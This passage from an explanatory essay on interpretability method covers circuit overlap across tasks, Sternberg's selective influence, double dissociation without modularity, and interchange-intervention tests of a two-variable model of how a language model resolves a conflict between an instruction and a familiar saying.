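The answer for heads changes if $F$ is instead a value stored in the residual stream after layer 12. A programmer can then change $F$ without changing any of the heads, by overwriting the stored value after the heads have finished. Under the No De-Coupling theory, the heads are therefore causes of $F$, and the components of $F$ are entries in the layer-12 vector. Causal betweenness is a more useful standard for an engineer looking for something to switch off, because it includes everything through which the saying influences $F$.

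### When two processes share heads

All these accounts allow a part to belong to more than one mechanism. Craver and colleagues stress that a mechanism is always a mechanism for some particular activity, so there is no such thing as the mechanism of the worm. In the earlier example with $F = a_1 + a_2$ and $N = a_2 + a_3$, the second head is a component of both sub-processes. Disabling it changes $F$ and $N$ by the same amount, which leaves their comparison and the final word unchanged. A researcher who looks only at the final word would miss this head, so the disabling experiment needs separate measurements of $F$ and $N$.

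Researchers have measured the sharing of components mostly by comparing circuits, the sets of components responsible for a model's performance on particular tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) studied two tasks in GPT2-Medium, an early, small model. In one, the model completes a sentence such as "Robert gave a ring to" with the name of the other person mentioned. In the other, it gives the colour of one of three objects in a list. The paper used path patching, which copies one attention head's output from a different prompt and lets only chosen later parts of the network respond to the change.

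With a cut-off at the most important 2% of heads, the circuits shared 25 of 32 heads, or 78%. In both tasks, some heads detected a repeated word and others, called mover heads, copied the answer. Three of the unshared heads, called inhibition heads, steer the mover heads away from the wrong name in the name task. They were also active in the colour task but did not help, so recording their activity alone would have been misleading. The researchers then forced these three heads and one other to attend to the wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7% with no new errors, and the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as the researchers had expected from the name task. This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the 78% overlap because it shows that the heads interact in the same way on both tasks. Merullo and colleagues say that they have no exact way to quantify overlap,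 and that a circuit for comparing numbers in GPT2-Small shares essentially no heads with the name circuit.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five newer models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They measured the overlap of two circuits $A$ and $B$ with the Jaccard index,

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

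which is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common. With one method of finding circuits, those for different tasks had an average index of 0.56. A second method found such different circuits that the two methods' results for the same task overlapped by only 0.23.

They also tested the circuits by disabling them. Disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task only slightly more than disabling another task's circuit did, by 0.7 percentage points with the first method and 5.4 with the second. These circuits consisted largely of MLP blocks, each of which contains thousands of neurons. When Li and Subramani built circuits from individual neurons instead, disabling a task's own circuit did far more damage than disabling another's. But the neuron circuits varied more between examples. With the first method, a median of only 3.9% of the neurons that mattered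 on one example also mattered on at least half of the others, compared with 88.6% for heads and MLP blocks. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, also found evidence of modularity. Whether two tasks appear to share parts therefore depends heavily on the size of the parts.

An overlap figure also needs a baseline. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports average indices between 0.30 and 0.66 for variants of the same task. Those figures are for connections between components, so they are not directly comparable with 0.56, but they show that circuits can differ considerably even when the task barely changes. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), a study of flattery and lying, compares overlap with chance. It selects the top $\sqrt{N}$ of a model's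 $N$ heads for each task. Two random selections of that size would share on average

$$\frac{\sqrt{N} \times \sqrt{N}}{N} = 1$$

head, so anything well above one needs an explanation.

Some overlap between circuits is irrelevant to whether there are two sub-processes. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) warns that two tasks with yes-or-no answers may share only the machinery for answering. In the memo trap, both sub-processes affect the next word, so they must meet somewhere, and heads after that point belong to neither. Circuits that share few connections may also be able to do the same task, so *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) tests what circuits can do as well as how much they overlap. It runs a model on one task while replacing the activations on every connection outside the other task's circuit with those from an altered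 prompt. If the model still performs well, the other task's circuit can do the first task too.

### Separate parts or separate variables

These studies compare different tasks on different prompts, whereas the two-process description of an override concerns a single run. A head that serves two tasks can produce different outputs on different prompts. Within a run, it produces only one output at each position, so two sub-processes that use the head at the same position must share that output. They can do so because the output is a vector, and different directions in it can carry different variables.

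Even complete overlap is compatible with two variables. Suppose that

$$F = a_1 + a_2, \qquad N = a_1 - a_2.$$

Both variables depend on the same two heads, so the Jaccard index is 1. But raising each head's output by one half raises $F$ by 1 and leaves $N$ unchanged. As before, $F$ and $N$ are more than sums defined by an analyst only if the rest of the network responds to them.

Separate parts don't guarantee separate processes either. Two heads might each compute half of $D = 2s - 3c$ and add their results together. The heads share no parts, but together they perform a single process, because each mixes the saying with the instruction and neither carries $F$ or $N$.

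Two processes are therefore distinct only if they have separately changeable variables with their own inputs, though shared components can carry those variables. This also makes Li and Subramani's disabling results limited evidence about overrides. Switching off a whole head or MLP block removes every variable it carries, so we would expect a gap close to zero whether the model used one general process for every task or ran several processes through the same components. When the gap is that small, disabling whole components won't isolate the familiar sub-process, and an engineer has to intervene on something smaller than a head.

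## Selective influence and double dissociation

Psychologists had to divide mental processes into parts long before anyone could overwrite a neural network's activations. They could rarely change or measure the parts directly, so they varied the task and measured how people responded. Saul Sternberg, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, worked out when such experiments justify dividing a process into parts.

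### Separate modifiability

*Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures* (Sternberg, 2001) defines two sub-processes as modules if and only if they are separately modifiable, meaning that each can change without the other changing. The evidence for separate modifiability is selective influence, in which one factor changes process A but not B, and another changes B but not A. A factor is anything an experimenter varies, such as the brightness of a display. In the memo trap, replacing an obscure saying with a famous one should change $F$, the support for the familiar ending, but not $N$, while a more forceful instruction should change $N$ but not $F$.

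Researchers observe only measures of a process, such as how long it takes. Let the factors be $f$ and $g$ and the measures $M_A$ and $M_B$. Sternberg asks for four findings:

- $f$ changes $M_A$.
- $f$ does not change $M_B$.
- $g$ changes $M_B$.
- $g$ does not change $M_A$.

With only the first two findings, $M_B$ might be a measure that nothing changes. The third finding, that $g$ changes $M_B$, rules this out. But B might still never change without A, so the last finding is also needed. The last finding is weak evidence without the third, because $g$ might be too feeble to change anything.

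The method cannot detect a process that no available factor modifies. It also needs care when one process supplies information to another, because changing the first also changes the second's input. Sternberg advises measuring how the second process operates, not what it operates on. For example, a step that compares $F$ with $N$ gives different results when $F$ changes, even though the comparison rule stays the same.

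### A worked example

A pure measure reflects changes in one process only. Sternberg (2003), in *Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules*, illustrates this with a 1992 experiment by Osman and colleagues. A letter or digit appeared on the left or right of a screen. Its position determined which hand people should use, and its category determined whether they should respond at all. The experimenters varied both whether the correct hand was on the same side as the character and how hard it was to tell letters from digits.

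The measures came from electrical recordings over the parts of the brain that control the hands. When someone prepares to move one hand, the voltages on the two sides differ. The time until this difference appeared in the summed recordings from "respond" and "don't respond" trials measured how long people took to select a hand. The time until the recordings from the two kinds of trial diverged measured how long people took to decide whether to respond. The table gives the average effects for six people, with standard errors.

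| Change to the task | Effect on time to select a hand | Effect on time to decide whether to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Position calls for the opposite hand | 121 ± 17 ms | 3.3 ± 8.8 ms |
| Letters and digits harder to tell apart | 2.5 ± 5.0 ms | 43 ± 14 ms |

Each factor had a large effect on one measure and a negligible effect on the other, so Sternberg concludes that selecting a hand and deciding whether to respond are separate modules. Other features of the data indicate that they run in parallel.

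A claim that an effect is negligible should come with an upper bound, because a small or noisy experiment can miss a real effect. Sternberg calculates that the 2.5 ms effect could be as large as 15 ms at the usual 95% confidence level. By the same calculation, the 3.3 ms effect could be as large as 26 ms, which is more than half of the 43 ms in the same column. The evidence that the position rule does not affect the decision is therefore weaker than the evidence that letter difficulty does not affect the choice of hand.

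### Composite measures and rules of combination

Often only one measure is available and both processes contribute to it. To interpret such a composite measure, a researcher has to know or assume how the contributions combine. If they add, then

$$M_{AB}(f, g) = u(f) + v(g),$$

where $u$ is A's contribution and $v$ is B's. Changing $f$ from $f_1$ to $f_2$ then changes the measure by $u(f_2) - u(f_1)$, whatever the value of $g$. If the effect of one factor does depend on the level of the other, the factors interact, and either the rule or the assumption of selective influence is wrong.

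One of Sternberg's examples relies on a rule from physics, that voltages from different sources in the brain add. Kounios had people listen to nouns and respond only to names of body parts, while he recorded voltages on the scalp. Between 600 and 800 milliseconds after a word, its relation in meaning to the previous word changed the voltage by 1.3 ± 0.2 microvolts, and how often the previous word had been repeated changed it by 2.1 ± 0.4. The interaction was 0.01 ± 0.3, as expected if the two factors affected separate sources. In the preceding 200 milliseconds, the same factors interacted substantially, so two processes can be separable at one stage and not at another.

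Without a known rule, the choice of scale can create an interaction. In the memo-trap example, suppose that the log-odds of the familiar ending are $2s - 3c$ and that no third ending is possible. Raising the familiarity $s$ from 0 to 2 adds 4 to the log-odds at every strength of instruction. But it adds 0.48 to the probability when $c = 0$ and 0.68 when $c = 1$. A researcher who expected the contributions to add on the probability scale would wrongly conclude that they were not separate.

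### Dividing one task or comparing two

Sternberg distinguishes this method from the more common one of comparing tasks. In a double dissociation between tasks, one kind of damage or disruption impairs the first task more than the second, and another kind does the opposite. For example, Merabet and colleagues had people touch patterns of raised dots and judge either how rough the patterns felt or how far apart the dots were. Magnetic stimulation of the brain's touch area made roughness judgements less sensitive and had little effect on distance judgements. Stimulation of the visual area made distance judgements less sensitive and had little effect on roughness judgements.

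The result shows that the tasks depend on different brain regions, but not that either task divides into parts. Sternberg lists four steps that each task might involve: moving the fingers, forming a percept, extracting the relevant quantity and turning it into a number. If the tasks share every step except extraction, the stimulation must have affected extraction. But the experiment doesn't test whether they share the other steps.

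The same limit on task comparisons applies to instruction overrides. Even if disabling some heads stopped a model from completing proverbs, and disabling others stopped it from following instructions, the model might still compute only $D$ on a memo-trap prompt, which involves both tasks.

### Reversed association

Additive effects are also weaker evidence for two modules than they may seem. In *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, Henson (2011) points out that additive effects don't imply two modules, even though two modules may imply additive effects, because a single module can add the two factors together and respond to the total. In the memo-trap example, the log-odds $2s - 3c$ are additive whether the network computes $F$ and $N$ separately or only $D$. Henson shows that interactions don't settle the question either, since one module with a non-linear response can produce them,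 even when one factor reverses the effect of the other.

Two measures are more informative than one. Henson assumes only that each is monotonic, meaning that it always rises or always falls as its module's output rises. If both measures depend on a single module, they must then always move in the same direction or always in opposite directions. So if support for "fonder" rises every time support for "heavy" falls, a single module could be responsible for both.

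Dunn and Kirsner described a pattern that one module cannot produce, which they called a reversed association. Between two conditions both measures move in the same direction, and between two others they move in opposite directions. The two-variable procedure produces it on these three prompts:

| Familiarity $s$ | Instruction $c$ | $F = 2s$ | $N = 3c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
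| 3 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

Both supports rise from the first prompt to the second, but from the second to the third $F$ rises and $N$ falls. This pattern would be impossible if both were monotonic measures of one variable, however the prompts affected that variable.

Henson treats Sternberg's selective effects on two measures as another case of the same principle, provided that the factors don't interact. The proviso matters for neural networks, because many contain units that output zero whenever their input is negative. Suppose that a network computes only $D = 2s - 3c$ and passes it to two such units, one of which receives $D$ and the other $-D$:

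| $s$ | $c$ | $F$ | $N$ | Unit receiving $D$ | Unit receiving $-D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

In the first three rows, the units behave exactly like $F$ and $N$, so a researcher who changed one factor at a time would obtain all four of Sternberg's findings from a single decision variable. The units differ from $F$ and $N$ only in the last row, where both factors change. Sternberg does require each invariance to hold at every level of the other factor, and he recommends testing all the combinations.

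The activations that represent the saying and the instruction can show a reversed association even in a network that decides by computing $D$, so the measures have to reflect the support for each ending.

### Double dissociation without modules

Neuropsychologists have relied heavily on double dissociations between patients. A single dissociation is ambiguous because one task may be harder. For example, many people can walk but not run, although both use the same legs. If one patient is worse at task I than at task II and another shows the reverse, difficulty alone cannot explain both cases, so researchers have often inferred separate modules.

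Ganis and Chater (1991), in *Can Double Dissociation Uncover the Modularity of Cognitive Processes?*, constructed a network that breaks this inference. It repeatedly computes

$$x_{n+1} = \lambda\, x_n (1 - x_{n-1}),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of feedback. Plotting each value against the previous one gives a spiral if $\lambda$ is below 2 and a loop if it is above 2. The network draws spirals with $\lambda = 1.95$ and loops with $\lambda = 2.05$. Large groups of units share each step of the calculation, and every unit contributes to both drawings.

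Damage that removes more excitatory than inhibitory connections weakens the feedback. If it multiplies $\lambda$ by 0.95, the setting for loops becomes about 1.95, so the network draws spirals at both settings. Damage that removes more inhibitory than excitatory connections can strengthen the feedback. If it multiplies $\lambda$ by 1.05, the setting for spirals becomes about 2.05, so the network draws loops at both settings. The two drawings therefore doubly dissociate, even though the network has no separate modules for spirals and loops.

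The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice had discounted earlier demonstrations of this kind because they used small networks in which single units mattered a lot. He said that in a convincing example, each unit should have little influence and the result should not depend on choosing the damage to suit it. Ganis and Chater designed their example to meet both conditions, but they accept that one example doesn't show that realistic networks commonly behave this way. They also note that their network cannot draw a loop and a spiral at the same time, whereas the two sub-processes in an override would have to be active together.

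Double dissociation can also suggest the wrong modules in a system that does have modules. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* (Chater and Ganis, 1991) describes a memory circuit of seven logic gates that can either repeat each symbol as it arrives or keep producing one stored symbol. One part of the circuit lets input through or blocks it, another holds the last value, and both tasks use both parts. Five kinds of damage stopped only the repeating, nine stopped only the storing and sixteen stopped both. The usual inference from these results, that the circuit has one module for each task, would be wrong.

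Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, studied a network that learned to read. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that the network turned a word's spelling into its meaning through feed-forward connections, which pass activity onwards, and recurrent connections, which feed activity back. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words, so they benefited more from the recurrent connections. Damage to the feed-forward connections mainly impaired abstract words, while damage to the recurrent connections mainly impaired concrete ones. Random damage to either pathway could also produce either deficit. The network had two distinct sets of connections, but neither was a module for one kind of word.

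Chance can also produce apparent double dissociations. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with a single route in which they were the two tails of a bell curve of performance. A researcher who damages many copies of a network and reports the most lopsided ones should expect to find some apparent double dissociations.

Defenders reply that double dissociation was meant as evidence for separate modules, not proof. According to Davies, in *Double Dissociation*, it supports separate modules by inference to the best explanation, and neural networks have added to the explanations that researchers must compare. Bullinaria and Chater (2010), in *Double dissociation, modularity, and distributed organization*, dispute Müller's claim that neural networks show double dissociations to be possible in fully distributed systems. Researchers in this debate have repeatedly asked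 whether results from small damaged networks would hold in larger ones. Writing alone, Chater rejects double dissociation as a general method for discovering structure and says that each case must be judged on its merits, alongside other evidence. Davies's and Chater's positions are closer than they sound, since both make the conclusion depend on how well the rival explanations fit.

### Two routes for copying text

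*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to language models. An induction head helps a model repeat earlier text by finding the previous occurrence of the current token and copying whatever followed it. Feucht and colleagues argue that models also have concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of whole words. They compare this with human reading, where some patients with brain damage understand a word but cannot sound it out, such as one who read "canary" as "parrot".

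They studied Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. To find the heads, they gave a model a sequence of random tokens ending in a word such as "waxwing", followed by the start of the same sequence. They then copied one head's output from this run into a run where the first half had different tokens. A head received a high concept score if copying its output raised the probability of the word's second token, "ax", which comes one step after the token being predicted. For the token score, they used random tokens in place of the word, and a head scored high if copying its output raised the probability of the next token. The two scores were negatively correlated in three models and uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b.

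They then disabled the highest-scoring heads by replacing their outputs with averages from 1,024 random documents. Each test prompt listed ten words and then began a second list that repeated, translated or otherwise transformed them, with 1,024 prompts per task. Llama-2-7b gave the clearest results:

| Task | Token heads disabled | Concept heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | fails | unaffected |
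| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | largely unaffected | accuracy falls |
| Copying English words | unaffected | unaffected |

With 32 token heads disabled, the same model paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have copied exactly. Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

The dissociation was less clean in the other models. In OLMo-2-7b, disabling concept heads also harmed the copying of nonsense. In Pythia-6.9b, disabling token heads also harmed translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for this, but suggest that the two routes may be partly fused in Pythia because it had much less training. The separation was also weaker for single-token words, and every model had a few heads that seemed to act as both concept and token heads.

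For Llama-2-7b, this is a convincing double dissociation between tasks. There were enough prompts to estimate each accuracy to within about 3 percentage points, so imprecision is unlikely to explain why some tasks appeared unaffected. Feucht and colleagues also knew exactly which heads they had disabled, whereas neuropsychologists have to infer the effects of an injury. The result for nonsense tokens is partly expected from how the heads were selected, since the token score picks heads that copy random tokens. The result for translation is more informative because the concept score did not involve translation.

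It does not meet Sternberg's standard for dividing the process of copying ordinary text, because accuracy on a task is not a pure measure of a route. English copying makes this plain. If either route is enough to copy a word, the routes fail independently, and their chances of success are $p_T$ and $p_C$, accuracy follows a multiplicative rule:

$$1 - p = (1 - p_T)(1 - p_C).$$

Two routes that each succeed 90% of the time would together succeed 99% of the time, and disabling one would lower accuracy only to 90%. The unaffected score therefore hides the loss of a whole route. Disabling both sets of heads would test this explanation. The output also can't show that the wording survived without the meaning, because an exact copy preserves both. Researchers would need to measure variables inside the network to assess the two routes separately while a model copies English.

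Another experiment by Feucht and colleagues comes closer to the standard because it divides a single task. They copied the outputs of concept heads from a prompt that translated "child" from Spanish to Italian into one that translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. Llama-2-7b then produced the Chinese word for "child", and the effect was strongest with 80 heads. They also copied the outputs of function vector heads, which carry information about which task to perform, from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one. This changed the output language to English without changing the meaning.

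One intervention changed the meaning but not the language, and the other did the reverse, which is Sternberg's pattern of four findings. A general parameter like $\lambda$ would not easily explain this pattern, because the concept heads transferred a particular word. To complete the design, a researcher could copy the concept heads' outputs from the Spanish prompt and the function vector heads' outputs from the French prompt into the same Japanese-to-Chinese run. If the two influences are separate, the model should answer "child" in English.

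## Testing a two-process model with interchange interventions

Researchers can insert states from two other prompts into a run of Llama-2-7b and check whether it answers "child" in English. No ordinary prompt produces such a run. To test a two-process description on these runs, researchers need a prediction for each one, which a causal model supplies. The formal definition of causal abstraction specifies which of these predictions must be correct.

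### What a causal abstraction has to get right

Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the low-level model, which here is the network with all its activations. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the high-level model, such as the two-variable procedure for the memo trap. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define an exact transformation with one equation, which has to hold for every intervention $i$ in a chosen set:

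$$\tau(\mathsf{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathsf{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}).$$

- $i$ is an intervention on the network, such as overwriting part of an activation, and $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the network with that change in place.
- $\mathsf{Run}$ gives the values of all the variables once the computation has finished.
- $\tau$ translates the state of the network into values of $\mathcal{H}$'s variables. It might translate one layer-12 vector as $F = 6$ and $N = 3$.
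- $\omega$ translates interventions. It might translate "overwrite the component along $v$ with 6" as "set $F$ to 6".

A researcher can change the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the change first and then run $\mathcal{H}$ with it. The equation holds if both procedures give the same result. When $i$ changes nothing, the equation requires only that $\mathcal{H}$ describe ordinary runs correctly. The other interventions test what would happen if a variable took a different value.

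Both translations may be undefined for some of the network's states and changes, since a vector that no prompt produces may not correspond to any value of $F$. But every state of $\mathcal{H}$, and every change to it in the chosen set, must have a counterpart in the network. If that set includes every way of fixing $F$ and $N$, every combination of their values needs a counterpart, so the definition requires independent fixability.

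The interventions must also behave like ordinary settings of variables. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) require that setting two different variables gives the same result in either order, and that setting one variable twice keeps only the later value. Under these rules, part of a number or vector can count as a variable. For example, an intervention could fix the tens digit of a whole number at 1, turning 472 into 412, while the other digits still depend on whatever computed the number. Components of an activation along perpendicular directions follow the same rules.

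### Grouping activations and changing coordinates

The simplest way to obtain $\mathcal{H}$ from a network is to group activations. Each variable $X$ of $\mathcal{H}$ gets its own group, and a function $\pi_X$ translates the group's activations into a value of $X$. Groups cannot overlap, and some activations may belong to none. If the equation holds under these translations, $\mathcal{H}$ is a constructive abstraction of the network, which means it omits some of the network's detail but describes causes and effects correctly.

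Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example based on a task that psychologists have used with infants and chimpanzees. The input is two pairs of objects, and the question is whether the pairs are alike in being matched or unmatched. With objects coded as 0 or 1, a circuit can solve the task in two steps. Writing $[\,\cdot\,]$ for 1 if a statement is true and 0 if it is false, the circuit computes

$$E_1 = [x_1 = x_2], \qquad E_2 = [x_3 = x_4], \qquad Z = [E_1 = E_2].$$

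A network with 13 variables implements this circuit. It has four inputs, two layers of four hidden units, and one output. The first layer computes

$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \max(0, x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \max(0, x_4 - x_3).$$

Let $p = h_1 + h_2$, which is 0 if the first pair match and 1 if they don't, and let $q = h_3 + h_4$ be the same for the second pair. The remaining layers compute

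$$y = \max(0,\; |p - q| - 0.99p - 0.99q).$$

The units $h_1$ and $h_2$ form the group for $E_1$, which is 1 when they are equal. The units $h_3$ and $h_4$ form the group for $E_2$. The answer $Z$ is 1 when $y$ is 0. The four units in the second layer belong to no group.

| First pair | Second pair | $p$ | $q$ | $y$ | $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| match | match | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| match | differ | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
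| differ | match | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| differ | differ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

These rows show only that the outputs are right. To test for the intermediate variables, we take the input $(0,0,0,1)$, where only the first pair matches, and the input $(0,1,1,1)$, where only the second pair does. Both give $Z = 0$. We then run the network on the first input but replace $h_1$ and $h_2$ with their values from the second. This changes $p$ to 1 and leaves $q$ at 1, so $y = 0$ and $Z = 1$. The circuit predicts the same change, because $E_1$ and $E_2$ are now both 0.

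Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues built a larger version for three shapes and wrote code to check all the swaps. There are 81 inputs, 6,561 ways to pair an input with a source for one intermediate variable, and 531,441 ways to pair it with separate sources for both variables. A language model has too many possible swaps to check them all, so researchers have to sample them.

Trained networks rarely divide this neatly into groups of units. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a network trained on the same task in which researchers could not find the circuit by grouping units, but could find it after rotating the coordinates of one layer. A rotation is a translation, meaning a one-to-one redescription of the network's variables. $\mathcal{H}$ is an abstraction under translation if it is a constructive abstraction of the redescribed network.

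A small example from Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues shows why this extra step matters. Their network outputs 1 only if the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, and its two hidden units hold the inputs in coordinates tilted by 20 degrees:

$$y_1 = 0.94x_1 + 0.34x_2, \qquad y_2 = -0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2.$$

The output is 1 if the weighted sum $1.28y_1 + 0.60y_2$ equals 2, allowing for rounding. Suppose a researcher runs the network on $(0,1)$ and wants to replace its value of $x_1$ with the value from $(1,0)$. The result should be the state for $(1,1)$, with output 1. Copying the unit $y_1$ makes the weighted sum about 1.77, so the output is 0. If the researcher instead rotates both states back by 20 degrees, copies the first coordinate and then reverses that rotation, the weighted sum is 2 and the output is 1.

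Other translations are much stranger than rotations. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss another circuit for the equality task, which computes the whole answer $T$ from all four inputs in one step. It also computes $E_1$ but never uses it, so overwriting $E_1$ has no effect on the answer. However, the second pair match exactly when $E_1 = T$, so an analyst can recover the two-step circuit by defining $E_2$ as $[E_1 = T]$. Setting $E_1$ to 1 in the redescribed circuit means holding the old $E_1$ at 1 and replacing the function for $T$ with one that compares only $x_3$ and $x_4$.

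The same move works for the memo trap. If a network decides by computing $D$ and also holds an unused copy of $F$, defining $N$ as $F - D$ lets us describe it as comparing $F$ with $N$. Geiger, Harding and Icard treat abstraction under translation as a necessary condition for implementing an algorithm. This condition excludes very little unless the translations are limited, because Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that unrestricted translations can fit almost any suitable algorithm to almost any network that performs the task.

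### The procedure

Researchers test $\mathcal{H}$ by making many swaps and counting how often it predicts the result. For one variable $X$, the procedure is:

1. Choose the part of the network's state that should correspond to $X$, such as two units or a direction in the layer-12 vector.
2. Choose a base input $b$ and a source input $s$ on which the network and $\mathcal{H}$ already give the same outputs.
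3. Run $\mathcal{H}$ on $s$ and note the value of $X$. Then run $\mathcal{H}$ on $b$ with $X$ held at that value. The output is the prediction.
4. Run the network on $s$ and save the chosen part of its state. Then run it on $b$, overwrite that part with the saved values, and let the remaining layers run as usual.
5. Record whether the network's output matches the prediction, and repeat with other pairs of inputs.

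The share of matches is the interchange intervention accuracy. If $\mathcal{L}(b_j, s_j)$ and $\mathcal{H}(b_j, s_j)$ are the two outputs after swap $j$, the accuracy over $n$ swaps is

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \big[\,\mathcal{L}(b_j, s_j) = \mathcal{H}(b_j, s_j)\,\big].$$

If the base and the source are always the same input, the swaps change nothing and the formula gives $\mathcal{H}$'s ordinary accuracy in predicting the network's outputs. A high score is therefore weak evidence for $\mathcal{H}$ unless the inputs are paired so that the swaps change the output that $\mathcal{H}$ predicts.

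Whatever state the network has on a source input counts as the value that $\mathcal{H}$ computes for that input, so a researcher does not have to decide in advance what $F = 6$ looks like inside the network. This fails if two inputs leave the network in the same state but $\mathcal{H}$ gives them different values of $X$. The state would then have to represent both values, so $\mathcal{H}$ is not an abstraction under that alignment.

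Swaps test more than disabling a head or steering does. Disabling a head only tests a model whose single intermediate variable records whether the head is on or off. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that such experiments may show that a network uses a concept, but not how. Steering can push an activation to a value that no input produces. It could even change the output through an activation that is the same on every prompt, and so does not help the network tell prompts apart. Swaps copy values that the network produces on real inputs, although combining them with the original values may create an unfamiliar state and can produce artefacts.

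### Learning where the variables are

The procedure requires a guess about which part of the state corresponds to $X$. Distributed alignment search replaces this guess with a search over rotations. It starts with an activation vector $h$ of $n$ numbers and an orthogonal matrix $Q$, whose columns are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The first $k$ columns, $Q_k$, span the subspace for $X$. To perform a swap, the method replaces the base's vector $h_b$ with

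$$h' = h_b + Q_k Q_k^{\top}(h_s - h_b),$$

where $h_s$ is the vector from the source. Within the subspace, $h'$ has the source's values. In every perpendicular direction it keeps the base's values. With $k = 1$ this is the same as overwriting the component along one direction $v$.

The remaining layers then turn $h'$ into probabilities for the next word. If $\mathcal{H}$ predicts the word $w^*_j$ after swap $j$, the method adjusts $Q$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss

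$$\ell(Q) = -\sum_j \log P(w^*_j \mid h'_j).$$

The loss is small when the network gives high probability to the words that $\mathcal{H}$ predicts. The search changes only $Q$, and the network's weights stay fixed. When $\mathcal{H}$ has several intermediate variables, each gets its own block of columns, and the training swaps can take each variable from a different source.

The search looks for an alignment that makes $\mathcal{H}$ succeed, so accuracy should be measured on swaps that were not used in training. For a memo-trap experiment, these should include new sayings and new wordings of the instruction, because an alignment that works only for the training prompts may have fitted their peculiarities.

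Restricting the search to rotations also reduces the risk of finding structure that the network lacks. Suppose a network stores only $D$ and an unused copy of $F$, along perpendicular directions. Changing $F$ while preserving $N = F - D$ requires changing both stored values by the same amount. No rotated subspace reproduces that change for every pair of inputs, because copying any part of $D$ also brings in part of the source's $N$. It is an empirical question whether networks store their variables in a form that a rotation can find. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that was stored non-linearly, but small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store symbols non-linearly.

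### A swap that separates two strengths from their margin

The numbers in this example are invented. Let $A$ be the strength of the familiar ending and $B$ the strength of the instructed ending, corresponding to $F$ and $N$ respectively. The network outputs the familiar word if $A > B$. On prompt P, $(A, B) = (3, 2)$, and on prompt Q, $(A, B) = (1, 0)$, so it outputs the familiar word on both.

If we run P with the value of $A$ from Q, the two-variable model has $(A, B) = (1, 2)$ and predicts the instructed word. A network that represents only the margin $A - B$ has the value 1 on both prompts. Copying its state from Q into P leaves the margin unchanged, so the network still outputs the familiar word.

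| Base | Source | Strength copied | New $(A, B)$ | Two-variable prediction | Network carrying only $A - B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Q | $A$ | (1, 2) | instructed | familiar |
| P | Q | $B$ | (3, 0) | familiar | familiar |
| Q | P | $A$ | (3, 0) | familiar | familiar |
| Q | P | $B$ | (1, 2) | instructed | familiar |

The margin-only network also shows how the alignment itself can fail. P and Q put the network in the same state, so that state would have to represent both $A = 3$ and $A = 1$.

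Half the swaps in the table don't distinguish between the models, and the proportion is usually higher. After a swap, a margin-only network has the source's margin, so it always gives the source's answer. If the researcher has copied something irrelevant, the network gives the base's answer. A swap can therefore provide evidence against both explanations only if the two-variable model predicts an answer that differs from the answers to both original prompts. With only two possible words, both prompts must yield the same word, and the model must predict the other word after the swap.

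Suppose $A$ and $B$ can each be any whole number from 0 to 3, and a researcher copies $A$ between every ordered pair of prompts, for a total of $16 \times 16 = 256$ swaps. The two-variable prediction differs from both original answers in only 20 of them (8%). A margin-only network would match the prediction in 176 swaps (69%), and so would a network in which the copied state did nothing. Both would score zero on the 20 discriminating swaps. In this example, a network with neither variable can therefore reach 69% accuracy on random pairs, so that score would not be even partial support for two variables.

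To choose discriminating pairs, a researcher needs estimates of $A$ and $B$ before the swap. They might estimate $A$ from the probability of the familiar ending without any instruction, and $B$ from how reliably the model follows the same instruction with an unfamiliar sentence. The estimates only need to be accurate enough to determine whether the copied strength is larger or smaller than the one that stays in place.

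The swap must also happen at the right place in the network. Even a margin-only network receives the saying and the instruction as separate words, so replacing P's saying near the input would change the margin and could produce the instructed word, just as the two-variable model predicts. One way to detect this is to use sayings with different endings. If P's saying usually ends in "fonder" and Q's in "gold", then after copying a strength, the likely outputs for P should still be "fonder" and "heavy". If "gold" becomes likely instead, the copied state carried the saying and not just the strength of its ending.

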